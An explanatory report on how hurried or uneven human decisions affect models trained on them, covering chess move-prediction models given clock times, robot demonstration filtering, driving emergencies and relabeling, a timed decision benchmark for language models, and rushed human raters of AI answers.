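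A more thorough solution is to show experts recordings of emergencies, let them decide without hurrying what the driver should have done, and replace the driver's decision with theirs. But the experts may know how the emergency ended or notice things the driver could not see, so they should judge only from what was visible to the driver at the time.

### Giving the model the time available

With conditioning, a builder can use the same model to predict people's decisions or to get good ones. For prediction, the builder enters the time the person really has, and for good decisions, a generous amount of time whatever the situation.

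This works best if the data include both hurried and considered decisions in similar situations. The emergencies in the data contain only hurried decisions, so the model has to combine what it learned from them with what it learned about haste elsewhere. Suppose that in ordinary situations people choose correctly 90% of the time with ample time and 60% of the time in a hurry, so ample time multiplies the odds of a correct choice by six. If people in an emergency choose correctly 40% of the time, the same multiplier would give 80% for unhurried people. But the data can't confirm that estimate, and the effect of time may be different in emergencies. The model may also ignore how much time a person has in an emergency, because that never varied in the emergencies it learned from.

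Telling the model how much time a player had available is safer than telling it how much time the player took. Chess players often think longest when they are stuck, so a model given the time they took might imitate a stuck player when asked for a move that took a long time.

A robot experiment suggests what conditioning might achieve. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, compared demonstrations by experienced and inexperienced people who steered a simulated robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. Models trained only on the inexperienced group needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations as those trained on the experienced group to succeed equally often within 25 seconds. With a limit of 100 seconds, they needed only 1.11 times as many, because most of the difference was in speed.

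Adding the weaker demonstrations to an existing set of good ones improved the model. But a set with equal numbers from each group needed 13% more demonstrations than predicted from the value of each group's demonstrations separately. With the longer time limit, models trained on 100 mixed demonstrations succeeded less often than models trained on 100 weaker ones (47% against 52%). Guo and colleagues suggest that the groups' different speeds may give the model conflicting examples of what to do in the same situation.

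Telling the model which group each demonstration came from might remove this conflict, but Guo and colleagues did not test that. Their weaker group was inexperienced and slow rather than hurried, so the figures may not apply to haste. Chess allows a more direct comparison, because the clock shows who was hurrying.

| Response | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Use the records unchanged | Haste adds little bias, or the model only has to predict people in the same mix of conditions | The model learns mistakes that many hurried people share |
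| Filter out hurried examples | The remaining examples cover every important situation | The model never sees situations that occur only under pressure |
| Give hurried examples less weight | The builder knows roughly how large the bias is | The weight is wrong if the bias varies or the estimate is poor, and rare situations almost disappear |
| Learn the weights | Some people or examples are reliable, and the method can identify them | Everyone is hurried, or the method mistakes a common error for good behavior |
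| Condition on the time available | The effect of time is similar across situations | The model guesses wrongly about situations for which it has no considered examples |
| Collect considered judgments of the same cases | People can judge the case fairly afterward | The cost is too high, or hindsight distorts the judgments |

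## What happened when chess models dropped, kept or labeled hurried moves?

Chess models that receive the clock as an input predict hurried moves better than models that don't, and they reproduce people's mistakes in time trouble more accurately. It is less certain that such a model can learn from hurried players and then play as those players would with ample time. Most of the evidence comes from one experiment, in which Dziwniel and Lu trained two nearly identical models and gave only one of them the clock.

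### Why chess suits the question

Lichess records each player's clock to the nearest second, and an engine can grade every move. Players also have ratings, so researchers can compare hurried and unhurried moves by people of similar skill.

The grading is perfect for endgames with six or fewer pieces, because computers have worked out the result of every such position. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, used these results to find blunders, which they defined as moves that throw away a certain win or draw. In three-minute games, the blunder rate hardly changed while players had more than about ten seconds left, but it rose sharply as the clock approached zero.

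The position had a larger effect on how often players blundered than the time left did. Players with about ten seconds left blundered less often than players with over a minute left if the share of legal moves that were blunders was 20 percentage points lower in their positions. This makes hurried and unhurried moves harder to compare, because players usually run short of time late in a game, when the positions are different too.

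### Dropping hurried moves

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built Maia, the first of a family of models that predict human moves, by training nine networks, each on 12 million games between players in one narrow band of ratings. They left out games that gave each player a minute or less. From the rest, they removed every move made after either player had dropped below 30 seconds, even if the player making the move still had plenty of time.

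The aim was to avoid near-random moves and games that players treat as races against the clock. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) kept the 30-second rule and used only rapid games, which last roughly 8 to 25 minutes. It argued that rushed decisions could "skew the true representation of a player's skill". That is a good reason if skill means what a player can do with enough time. But a rating also reflects how a player handles time trouble, because games lost in time trouble count toward it.

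*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which was trained only on blitz games, a format Tang and colleagues had excluded as too rushed. The training data still leaves out the rest of a game after a player first falls below 30 seconds on the clock. Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of human moves on a test set that also left out moves made in time trouble.

Hurried moves are far from random, however. In Dziwniel and Lu's data, even the model that wasn't given clock times predicted 56.6% of the moves by players with less than 5% of their time left, and 54.2% of the moves by players with more than half left. No model could predict more than half of a set of random moves. The difference between the two figures doesn't show that haste makes people more predictable, because late positions may simply be easier to predict.

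The 30-second limit is also crude. It covers the last sixth of a three-minute clock but only the last twentieth of a ten-minute one, and it doesn't account for any seconds that players gain with each move. If Anderson and colleagues' result holds beyond simple endgames, many of the discarded moves are no worse than usual. But players in Dziwniel and Lu's data with between 5% and 20% of their time left were already hurrying, even if their moves were still sound. They took 2.4 seconds a move, about half as long as players with more time.

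Leaving moves made in time trouble out of the tests as well as the training data makes it hard to tell how much the filter hurts a model's predictions. Only about a third of the moves in Dziwniel and Lu's test set, which has the usual Lichess mix of formats, meet all of Maia-3's test conditions. Maia-3 correctly predicted 57.5% of those moves, compared with 55.5% of the whole set.

### Keeping them without the clock

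*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach with a model called Allie, trained on 91 million blitz games, including the moves made in time trouble. Allie receives the moves so far, both players' ratings and the time limit, but not how much time is left. It also predicts how long a person would think, but that prediction is an output and gives the model no information about whether the player is in a hurry.

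Allie predicted 55.7% of human moves. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on moves made with at least 30 seconds remaining, so this figure doesn't measure Allie's accuracy in time trouble.

A model like this can still learn about haste indirectly. In a three-minute game, a player on move 50 is usually short of time, so the model may associate late positions with hurried mistakes. It would then make those mistakes in late positions even when imitating a player with plenty of time.

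An online trial provides weak evidence that training on hurried moves may lead a chess model to blunder. In the trial, 2,412 people played 7,483 games against versions of Allie and Maia, and players repeatedly mentioned Allie's blunders late in the game. But they knew they were playing a bot, and Allie's predictions of human moves became more accurate toward the end of games. The blunders could also have been unrelated to hurried training data.

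### Adding the clock

Kumar S trained Otter on rapid games only and compared three versions. The first used the board and the players' ratings and correctly predicted 47.6% of moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.9%, and adding the time limit and the remaining time raised it to 55.2%. The time information improved accuracy in all 11 rating bands, by 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points.

That gain is surprisingly large for rapid games, where players have ample time for most moves. It is about three times the overall gain in Dziwniel and Lu's experiment, which included much faster games. Some of the gain may therefore come from something other than haste. For example, the remaining time also indicates how far the game has progressed.

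Kumar S reports that Otter predicts too few blunders and suggests that this is because blunders are rare in the training data. A simpler explanation is that the test counts only the model's most probable move. Suppose 12% of players blunder in a position, split evenly among four bad moves. Each bad move then has a probability of 3%, so none of them will be the top prediction even if the model's probabilities are right. To see whether a model blunders as often as people do, researchers have to sample moves from its probabilities.

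In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) steer a chess network with written prompts. In one version of their model, the prompts can include the remaining time and how long the previous move took.

### Two models, one with the clock

Dziwniel and Lu started from the design of Maia-3 and added four inputs: the time limit, each player's remaining time, and how long the last eight moves had taken. They trained one model with this information and another with zeros in its place. The models were otherwise almost identical, but the clock-aware one had a small extra output for predicting losses on time. Both trained for a million steps on data drawn from the same 1.8 billion positions. Nearly all of the data came from bullet (one-minute-style), blitz and rapid games, in equal shares. The test used about 1.5 million moves from later games.

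| Share of time left | Clock-aware model | Clock-blind model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 54.8% | 54.2% | 0.58 |
| 20–50% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 0.81 |
| 5–20% | 59.6% | 58.5% | 1.15 |
| Less than 5% | 59.1% | 56.6% | 2.45 |
| All moves | 56.2% | 55.5% | 0.73 |

The gain grew steadily as players ran out of time. It was also larger for stronger players, reaching 2.66 points for those rated 2100 to 2500 with under 5% of their time left. Dziwniel and Lu suggest that strong players respond to the clock more systematically, which makes the effect easier to learn. When they repeated the comparison with three pairs of models trained for a quarter as long, the average gains were similar, at 0.61 points overall and 2.36 in the most severe time trouble.

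Players made only about 3% of the test moves in severe time trouble, so those moves contribute less than a tenth of a point to the overall gain. Most of the gain comes from moves by players who seemed to have enough time. But some of these players were also hurrying, since half of a one-minute clock is only 30 seconds. The clock-blind model could not distinguish one-minute games from ten-minute ones.

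The models differ more clearly in the quality of their moves. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from each model's probabilities and graded them with an engine. With under 5% of the time left, people lost an average of 136 centipawns a move. The clock-aware model lost 1.4 more than people did, a difference that could be due to chance, while the clock-blind model lost 14.9 fewer.

With ample time, the clock-blind model instead played worse than people, as expected of a model that averages hurried and unhurried play.

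### The same boards with a different clock

These results do not separate the effect of the clock from the effect of the positions in which players run short of time. To separate them, Dziwniel and Lu took 183,426 positions in which the player had been short of time and changed only the clock-aware model's time inputs. They replaced both players' clocks and recent thinking times with values from a game with plenty of time left. The table shows how often each player or model blundered in the positions where less than 5% of the time was left.

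| Who chose the move | Time information | Blunders |
|---|---|---|
| People | Their real clock | 11.6% |
| Clock-aware model | The real clock | 11.4% |
| Clock-blind model | None | 9.5% |
| Clock-aware model | Ample time | 9.0% |

The last figure suggests that a model can learn from hurried play and still play unhurried moves on request. In another test, on a different sample of positions, the model's blunder rate rose gradually from 5.2% with a full clock to 8.8% with 2% of the time left, so it had learned a graded effect of time pressure, not just a switch between two styles.

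However, the players had reached these positions in haste, and giving the model more time does not undo their earlier moves. A player who had not rushed might never have faced such positions. This may be one reason the model still blundered 9.0% of the time with ample time, compared with 5.2% in the broader sample. The experiment estimates what would happen if a player in trouble suddenly received more time, not how the player would have done in an unhurried game.

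The model's predictions may also be unreliable for combinations of position and clock time that are rare in its training data. Players with a nearly full clock are usually in the opening, so late positions with a full clock are rare. Blunders may fall with a full clock partly because the model associates full clocks with the kind of play typical of openings. Slower games and time limits that add seconds after each move provide some late positions with ample time, but Dziwniel and Lu do not report the model's results on those alone.

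The results on move quality and the changed clock also come from a single pair of full-length training runs. The drop from 11.4% to 9.0% occurred within one model, so differences between runs cannot have caused it, but another run might respond more weakly to the clock. Asking for unhurried play gave 9.0% on these boards, only half a percentage point better than the clock-blind model's 9.5%. That gap is less certain than the drop because it is small and compares two separately trained models.

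Most importantly, no unhurried people played the same boards, so there is no human figure to compare with the 9.0%. The match between 11.6% and 11.4% shows only that the model predicts hurried people well. The model has removed less than half of the effect of haste if unhurried people would blunder 6% of the time on these boards, and too much if they would blunder 10% of the time.

Anderson and colleagues provide the nearest human comparison. Among players with similar ratings, in endgames where a similar share of the possible moves were blunders, those with more time left blundered less. This supports the direction of the model's response but not its size, since nobody assigned the players' clocks at random. Some endgames occur thousands of times in their data, so researchers could compare hurried and unhurried players on the same board. For more complicated positions, researchers could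 show new players boards from real games where someone was short of time, and randomly assign each player a time limit.

### Predicting people and playing well

There is already a good case for keeping hurried moves and including clock times in the training data when the goal is to predict people's moves. Dziwniel and Lu also trained a larger clock-aware model, which was 0.42 points more accurate than Maia-3 on the unhurried blitz positions that Maia-3 was designed for, and 4.92 points more accurate when players had under 5% of their time left. Training on hurried moves evidently did not stop the model from predicting unhurried ones. But the models also differed in training data and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of Maia-3's filter. A direct test would train the same model with and without the hurried moves.

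When Dziwniel and Lu gave the larger model clock readings from randomly chosen positions, it lost 4.3 points of its 4.92-point lead. This shows that the model relies heavily on the clock, but the drop probably exaggerates how much the clock helped, because a wrong reading can hurt the model more than having no reading.

A realistic practice opponent also has to move at a human pace. When players had under 5% of their time left, the smaller clock-aware model predicted an average of 1.3 seconds a move, close to the actual 1.2. The clock-blind model predicted 3.1 seconds, so a bot using its predictions would move noticeably too slowly. Dziwniel and Lu have not tested whether people find their model more lifelike to play against, and all their data come from Lichess.

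Training on unhurried moves can improve a model's play only so far, because even a perfect prediction of an unhurried player would include that player's mistakes. Search, in which a program examines possible continuations before it moves, made a much bigger difference to Allie. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at a rating of 2136 when it drew moves from its predictions and 2528 when it also searched, with more search in positions where it predicted that people would think longer. Both versions had learned from the same blitz games, including the hurried moves.

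Developers of chess models can also train them without human data. To build a strong player rather than a humanlike one, Monroe and colleagues trained the same kind of network on games the engine Leela Chess Zero had played against itself.

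## What do robot and driving datasets do with uneven demonstrations?

Robot developers rarely know how much time an operator felt they had. They select demonstrations by other signs, such as whether the task succeeded and how smooth the motion was, and they often cut out pauses. Slow demonstrations in these datasets are usually weaker, because beginners take longer. Road emergencies provide only hurried examples, so developers of driving systems have to create considered ones.

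### Where haste and fatigue could enter

An operator can guide a robot's arm by hand or steer it from a distance, which is called teleoperation. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared hand-guiding with teleoperation using either a virtual-reality controller or a small joystick-like device. One person gave 100 demonstrations of each task with each method. Hand-guiding produced the best models for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but not for pressing a pump, which takes force that the recording did not capture. In a separate user study, most of the 12 students said they would choose teleoperation for a large dataset because hand-guiding takes more physical effort.

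Teleoperation causes hesitation even without a deadline. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports that adding a 200-millisecond delay between an operator's command and the robot's response doubled the time needed to reach a 2-centimeter target, from about 13 seconds to 26, as operators overshot and corrected themselves. Inexperience also slows operators. Six operators started at 180 to 400 successful items an hour and reached 790 to 1,030 after five to seven weeks.

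There is much less evidence on fatigue. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) list fatigue, distraction and habit as threats to the quality of *RoboMIND 2.0*, their dataset of 310,000 demonstrations, and have staff check the videos. The Maniformer team found that operators reported discomfort after about 62 minutes with an ordinary screen but only 19 with a virtual-reality headset. In *From Canada to Japan* (2025), people who controlled a robot remotely rated the mental demand about 15% higher in their second session. Neither result shows what happens to a model trained on the later demonstrations.

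No published study appears to have trained separate models on demonstrations from the same operators when rested and when tired, or when hurried and unhurried. Researchers have instead compared operators by skill, which is an imperfect substitute because a tired expert may make different mistakes from a rested beginner.

### Mixing strong and weak operators

The best-known comparison is *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a benchmark called robomimic. Six people steered simulated robot arms with their smartphones. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each demonstrated most tasks 50 times. To put a square nut on a rod, the inexperienced pair took 357 time steps on average and the experienced pair took 185.

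The table shows how often the trained models succeeded at this task. The first model used only the current situation, while the second also used a memory of recent steps.

| Training data | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations, experienced pair | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 demonstrations, inexperienced pair | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Both sets together | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Adding the weaker demonstrations lowered the score of the model without memory by 12 points and raised the score of the model with memory by 7, although the gain is uncertain because results varied by several points between training runs. A possible reason is that a model with memory can use recent steps to distinguish direct from hesitant movement by the operator. It would then get some of the benefit of conditioning without any labels.

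Good demonstrations can also conflict with each other. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) describe one person who moves the robot arm across the table and then down to a nut, and another who moves it down and then across. Both ways work, but a model that switches between them halfway may fail.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a model on 50 demonstrations of the square-nut task from one skilled operator, and it succeeded 38.7% of the time. With 50 more from the same person, success rose to 54.3%. With 50 from the least compatible operator instead, it fell to 27.3%. They then scored the compatibility of each new action as

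c = 1 − min(d²/λ, 1)

where d is the distance between the operator's action and the one the first model would have taken, and λ is a cutoff. An identical action scores 1, and an action beyond the cutoff scores 0. The formula applies only in familiar situations. Where several copies of the model disagree about what to do, every action scores 1, because any example there is informative.

Filtering by this score raised the success rate from 27.3% to 37.3%, which is no better than leaving out the incompatible operator's demonstrations. Preventing the conflict worked better. Gandhi and colleagues showed new operators examples of the first operator's style, gave them a green or red signal as they worked, and rejected a demonstration if too many of its actions scored 0. Demonstrations collected this way improved success by up to 25 points, whereas those collected without feedback could lower it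 by 20.

However, the score measures agreement with the first operator, not quality. If that operator was rushing and had a bad habit, the filter would reject the demonstrations that could correct it.

### Does smoother mean better?

Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026), in *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, rank demonstrations without training a model first. They treat the path of the robot's hand as a signal and split it into slow and fast oscillations, much as an audio program splits sound into low and high notes. The score is the total power

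W = Σ |X_k|²

where X_k is the strength of the oscillation at frequency k. They expect shaky, corrective motion to raise W, so they discard the demonstrations with the highest scores.

In one study, removing half of the demonstrations from robomimic and from a second dataset by 15 non-experts raised average success across eight comparisons from 58% to 74%. Nearly all of the gain came from the non-experts' data, where average success rose from 25% to 55%. On robomimic it rose only from about 91% to 94%.

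In another test, five older adults taught a real robot to open a microwave, giving 15 to 20 demonstrations each. Removing the worst-scoring 40% of demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%, with 20 trials for each person's model. The researchers ended a session when the participant felt tired or uncomfortable, which probably kept some poor demonstrations out of the data, but they did not compare early demonstrations with late ones.

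It is doubtful that W measures smoothness. By a standard result in signal processing, Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies is

W = T · Σ |x_t|²

where x_t is the hand's position at step t and T is the number of steps. The order of the positions has no effect on this total, so a smooth path and a jerky one through the same points get the same score. Duration has a large effect. A demonstration that follows the same path at half the speed scores about four times as high.

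If the researchers' program matches their formula, the filter mostly removes long demonstrations. That would still work well on robomimic, where the weakest operators took nearly twice as long as the strongest. Sojib and colleagues compared W with path length and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), but not with duration. In a dataset where some operators had to rush, such a filter would tend to keep the rushed demonstrations and discard the careful ones.

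Other methods avoid assumptions about speed. *Quality over Quantity* (Lee, Min and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each demonstration reduces the model's errors on a separate set of demonstrations, so that set has to be good. Human inspection also has limits, because a successful demonstration, even an unhurried one, can still be hard for a robot to copy. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of an operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head, where it may slip out of the robot's grasp.

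### Why pauses make robots stall

Suppose an operator stops above a cup for one second to judge the distance, then lowers the gripper. At 30 images a second, the recording contains about 30 nearly identical images paired with "stay still" and one paired with "move down". A model that receives only the current image and always picks the most probable action will stay still. The next image will then be the same, so the model may never move. A model that sampled from its probabilities would eventually move, as would one that kept track of how long it had waited.

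*MoMaGen* (2025), a project on generating robot demonstrations, reports hesitation of this kind in simulation, where operators find depth hard to judge. It deletes any stretch of five steps in which no joint moves by more than a tiny threshold, and notes that frozen stretches do the most harm to models with little memory. *SCAP* (2026) defines idleness even more strictly, counting a step as idle only if all seven joint angles change by less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper's opening changes by less than a tenth of a millimeter. It deletes these steps but keeps the original timestamps, which still show how long the operator waited.

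Deleting pauses can hurt performance, because operators tend to pause just before the hardest movements. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) warn that filtering out pauses and small movements needs careful tuning and can make a robot less precise. They leave the pauses in the data and, when they detect that the robot has stalled during a task, nudge the arm back toward its starting position and let the model try again. This raised success rates by 5 to 10 percentage points in simulated two-armed tasks and by 15 to 35 points when a real robot hand inserted a connector.

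Removing idle steps also leaves detours in place. The Maniformer team trained four models on 100 demonstrations each, with pauses and detours in 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% of them. The demonstrations in the 80% set had longer paths and more jerk, a measure of shakiness, than those in the 0% set. The model trained on the 80% set reproduced about 90% of the extra path length but only 45% of the extra jerk. It took 32.6 seconds to finish the task, compared with 25.3 for the model trained on the 0% set.

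Some slow movements are worth copying. In another of the team's experiments, a block lay outside the robot's view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer arm. When operators already knew where the block was and reached straight for it, the trained model chose the correct arm about half the time, no better than chance. When they first made the robot lean over and look, the model chose correctly in all 30 trials. Selecting for short demonstrations would have favored the direct reaches, which produced the worse model.

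### A fast teacher and a slower learner

Even if an expert performs well at speed, a model trained on its demonstrations may not. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (Enwerem, Baras and Belta, 2026) used a simulated robot that had to pick up a parcel, turn it and slide it into a slot. The expert was a program, not a person, and gave 297 successful demonstrations at between half and double normal speed.

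At normal speed, the expert and the best model both succeeded in all 100 trials. At double speed, the expert succeeded in 84 and the model in 53. Most of the model's failures came from misaligning the parcel as it went into the slot. Two more models, identical except for their random starting values, fell from 70 successes to 36 and from 62 to 14.

The models did not preserve the expert's performance, even though they received the required speed as an input and the demonstrations covered the whole range of speeds. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 50 to 297 raised success from 27% to 100% at normal speed, but only from 46% to 53% at double speed. This is one simulated task, and it concerns fast movement more than hurried judgment. Still, it suggests that developers should test a model at the speeds it will face, because a perfect score at normal speed can hide much worse performance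 at higher speeds.

### Emergencies on the road

Developers can select driving data by driver, outcome or event. They might drop trips with traffic violations or search for rare events such as hard braking. But the same event can be a reason to discard one record and keep another. One driver brakes hard after looking at a phone, and another because a child has run into the road. The second record is worth keeping because records of calm driving can't replace it.

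However, a model that copies the second driver directly learns the driver's delay as well as the braking, although a computer could respond sooner. Suppose the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. At 50 kilometers an hour, the car travels 21 meters in that time. If the camera takes ten images a second, about 15 of them show the child while the recorded action is still to keep going. Behavioral cloning treats that action as correct in all 15.

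Simulation lets developers train a model on emergencies without a human decision to copy. They can recreate a near-collision, vary when a child appears, and penalize the model whenever it hits something. In 2018, Mayank Bansal and colleagues at Waymo, which makes driverless cars, reported that plain behavioral cloning was not good enough even with 30 million examples of driving. They altered recorded drives so that the car was off course, sometimes heading for a collision, and added penalties for crashes. But simulated pedestrians and drivers may not behave like real ones.

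A person can also take over when the model goes wrong. In *I3L* (2026), three operators corrected a robot as it hung up mugs, and the researchers retrained the model after each of three rounds. The share of the work that operators had to do themselves fell for all three, in one case from 34.6% to 19.9%. In a car, however, a last-second takeover is itself a hurried decision. It is good evidence that the model was doing something wrong, but weaker evidence of what the model should have done.

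### Relabeling after the event

The standard method for collecting experts' unhurried answers afterward is DAgger, which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Train a first model on people's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask an expert what the right action would have been in each situation.
4. Add the situations and the expert's answers to the data, retrain the model on everything, and repeat from step 2.

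The second step matters because a model's mistakes take it to places that good demonstrators never visit. If a model has a 1% chance of leaving the familiar path at each step and can't return, it has only a 37% chance of still being on the path after 100 steps. A driving model that drifts toward the edge of the road may have had no training examples of steering back from there. DAgger provides those examples. For cars, the second step is best done in a simulator, because the model must be allowed to make dangerous mistakes.

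For the child in the road, the expert would find the first image that shows the child and change the action from "keep going" to "brake" from that point on. The later images would then be slightly wrong, because they show a car that did not slow down in time. A simulator can replace them with images of how the road would have looked if the car had braked earlier.

Hindsight can also spoil these labels. If the expert brakes before the child appears, nothing in the model's input explains the braking, just as nothing in the robot's input explained the choice of one arm over the other. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) describes the same problem in teleoperation, where demonstrations that are consistent given the operator's cues can be inconsistent given only the model's input.

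Relabeling doesn't guarantee a good model. In Enwerem and colleagues' parcel task, the model trained with DAgger succeeded in at most 3% of trials at normal speed or faster, far less often than the models trained in other ways.

### When the model has a deadline

A deployed model may have more or less time to respond than people had when they made its training data. A driving model can respond in a fraction of a second even if it learned from an expert who spent ten minutes on one image. Language models that reason before they answer can take seconds, and the situation may change in that time.

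*StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tested this with eight simulated situations, including a support call in which the model must pause the recording while a customer reads out card details. Each decision stays in force until the model makes another, and the score is the share of time during which the decision in force is correct. If the right decision changes 20 times in 120 seconds and a model always decides correctly but two seconds late, its decision is wrong for 40 seconds and it scores 67%.

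The table shows six of the systems they tested. The scores are averages over situations that update every half second to every eight seconds.

| System | Accuracy ignoring time | Typical response time | Score with time counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning | 99.9% | 2.4 s | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low reasoning | 95.8% | 2.1 s | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | 81.9% | 1.4 s | 55.5% |
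| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning | 89.9% | 2.4 s | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | 43.5% | 1.3 s | 30.9% |
| Jev, a fast decision model | 62.4% | 0.2 s | 58.5% |

Answering without reasoning helped Terra, which remained fairly accurate, but badly hurt Luna, which did not. The best result, 69.5%, came from having a fast model give a provisional answer that Astra then corrected. Lin and Wang calculated that score from separate recordings of the two models, without running them together. The best choice also depends on how quickly the situation changes. With eight seconds between updates, Astra was the most accurate of the six, with a correct decision in force 87.5% of the time.

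## Can quick ratings stand in for considered ones?

Quick ratings can replace considered ones when the right answer is easy to see, raters make different mistakes, and several people rate each item. Under those conditions, the combined ratings of people who work far too fast can be as precise as those of people who take their time. Ratings of long AI answers often don't meet these conditions, because false claims can be hard to notice and hurried raters are likely to miss the same ones.

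### Deadlines, pay and checks

AI companies often hire raters through contractors and publish little about their working conditions, so much of the evidence comes from the workers themselves. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, AWU-CWA, a union at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. Among those given an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Of all respondents, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for, and median pay was $15 an hour.

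The survey probably overstates the problem somewhat because the organizers recruited through social media and workers' networks, where dissatisfied workers may be more likely to respond. The respondents also included content moderators and people who rate search results, whose tasks differ from comparing chatbot answers.

Journalists have described strict deadlines too. OSnews quotes a Bloomberg investigation in which Google's contractors checked chatbot answers on subjects such as medication doses and state laws, sometimes with only three minutes for each answer. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* adds that some earned as little as $14 an hour. Somebody comparing two 360-word answers at a reading speed of 240 words a minute would spend all three minutes reading and have no time to look anything up.

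Pay can make people rush even without a deadline. According to *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), most crowdsourcing tasks, which companies offer online to anyone willing to do them, pay a flat rate. If each comparison pays 50 cents, a worker who spends two minutes on each one earns $15 an hour, and a worker who spends one minute earns $30. A dataset would show that both were free to take longer, even though the more careful worker earned half as much.

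Unpaid time adds to the pressure. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South who were unpaid for about 34% of their working time. At that rate, $15 per paid hour comes to about $10 per hour worked.

Specialists earn far more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour and above for professionals such as programmers and lawyers. On December 5, 2026, the commercial job board AITraining.jobs (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*) showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates. These are offers rather than earnings, and a high hourly rate does not guarantee that workers have enough time for each answer.

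To catch careless raters, companies often mix in questions whose answers they already know, and reject the work of raters who get them wrong. These checks detect random clicking well, but they are less good at detecting raters who read every response without verifying its claims, unless some of the test questions contain false claims that sound true.

### Going too fast on purpose

The threat of rejection can also make people slower than necessary. Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016), in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*, argue that it leads crowd workers to examine even simple items for hidden difficulties. They instead showed workers a new image every tenth of a second and had them press the space bar whenever they saw, for example, a dog. The instructions explained that nobody could react to every dog in time.

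In a preliminary test, people pressed the key an average of 378 milliseconds after the image they were reacting to, and three more images had appeared by then. A program therefore had to work out which image each press referred to. It gave the most credit to images shown about 400 milliseconds before the press and less to those shown slightly earlier or later, then combined the credit from five workers who had seen the same images in different random orders.

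The shuffling lets the program correct the errors. Suppose a stream of 100 images contains five dogs, a worker presses once for each dog, and each press could refer to any of four images. The five presses then point to 20 images, 15 of which have no dog. An image without a dog has about a 16% chance of being among them. If five workers each see the images in a different order, the chance that all five point to that image is only about one in 10,000.

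The table compares these hurried workers with workers who set their own pace. Precision is the share of selected items that belonged to the category, and recall is the share of items in the category that the workers found. Three self-paced workers and five hurried ones judged each item, except for the articles, which had two hurried workers each.

| Task | Seconds per item, self-paced | Seconds per item, hurried | Precision, self-paced | Precision, hurried | Recall, self-paced | Recall, hurried |
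|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find images of a given kind | 1.7 | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 96% | 81% |
| Find positive tweets | 4.25 | 0.25 | 93% | 94% | 97% | 84% |
| Find words with a similar meaning | 6.23 | 0.6 | 89% | 88% | 94% | 86% |
| Find articles on a topic | 14.33 | 2 | 96% | 95% | 94% | 81% |

For images, the total working time per image fell from 5.1 seconds to half a second, with no loss of precision. The hurried workers missed more, but this can be acceptable when unlabeled images are plentiful, because a builder can show workers more of them. With ten hurried workers per image, recall reached 96%, and the method was still five times as fast as usual. In a survey of 200 workers, the hurried group did not report a significantly higher mental workload.

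However, the hurried workers disproportionately missed unusual examples of a category, which made up 72% of the images they missed. A dataset made this way would contain too few odd-looking dogs, and a model trained on it might fail to recognize them. Precision is calculated only from the images that the workers selected, so it would not reveal the problem.

The method also failed when Krishna and colleagues asked workers to press the key for images without a dog. At a tenth of a second per image, workers found only 31% of them, and recall reached 90% only when each image stayed on screen for half a second. A person can notice a dog at once but has to search the whole picture to be sure there isn't one.

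Checking an AI answer is often more like the second task. A rater can see at a glance that an answer is rude or in the wrong language. But the rater has to check every claim to confirm that none are false, and a fluent answer gives little hint of where to look.

Extra raters cannot make up for an error that most hurried raters miss. Suppose each hurried rater picks the better of two answers 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of five raters is then right 84% of the time, and a majority of 11 is right 92% of the time. Now suppose the worse answer is more polished and contains a hidden error, so each rater picks the better answer only 40% of the time. A majority of five is then right 32% of the time, and a majority of 11 is right only 25% of the time.

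### A time limit that slowed people down

Judging whether a document is relevant to a search is closer to rating AI answers, because both require reading. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, found that time limits improved these judgments and that 25 to 30 seconds per document worked best. The phrase "unexpected benefits" in the paper's title could easily be read to mean that haste helps.

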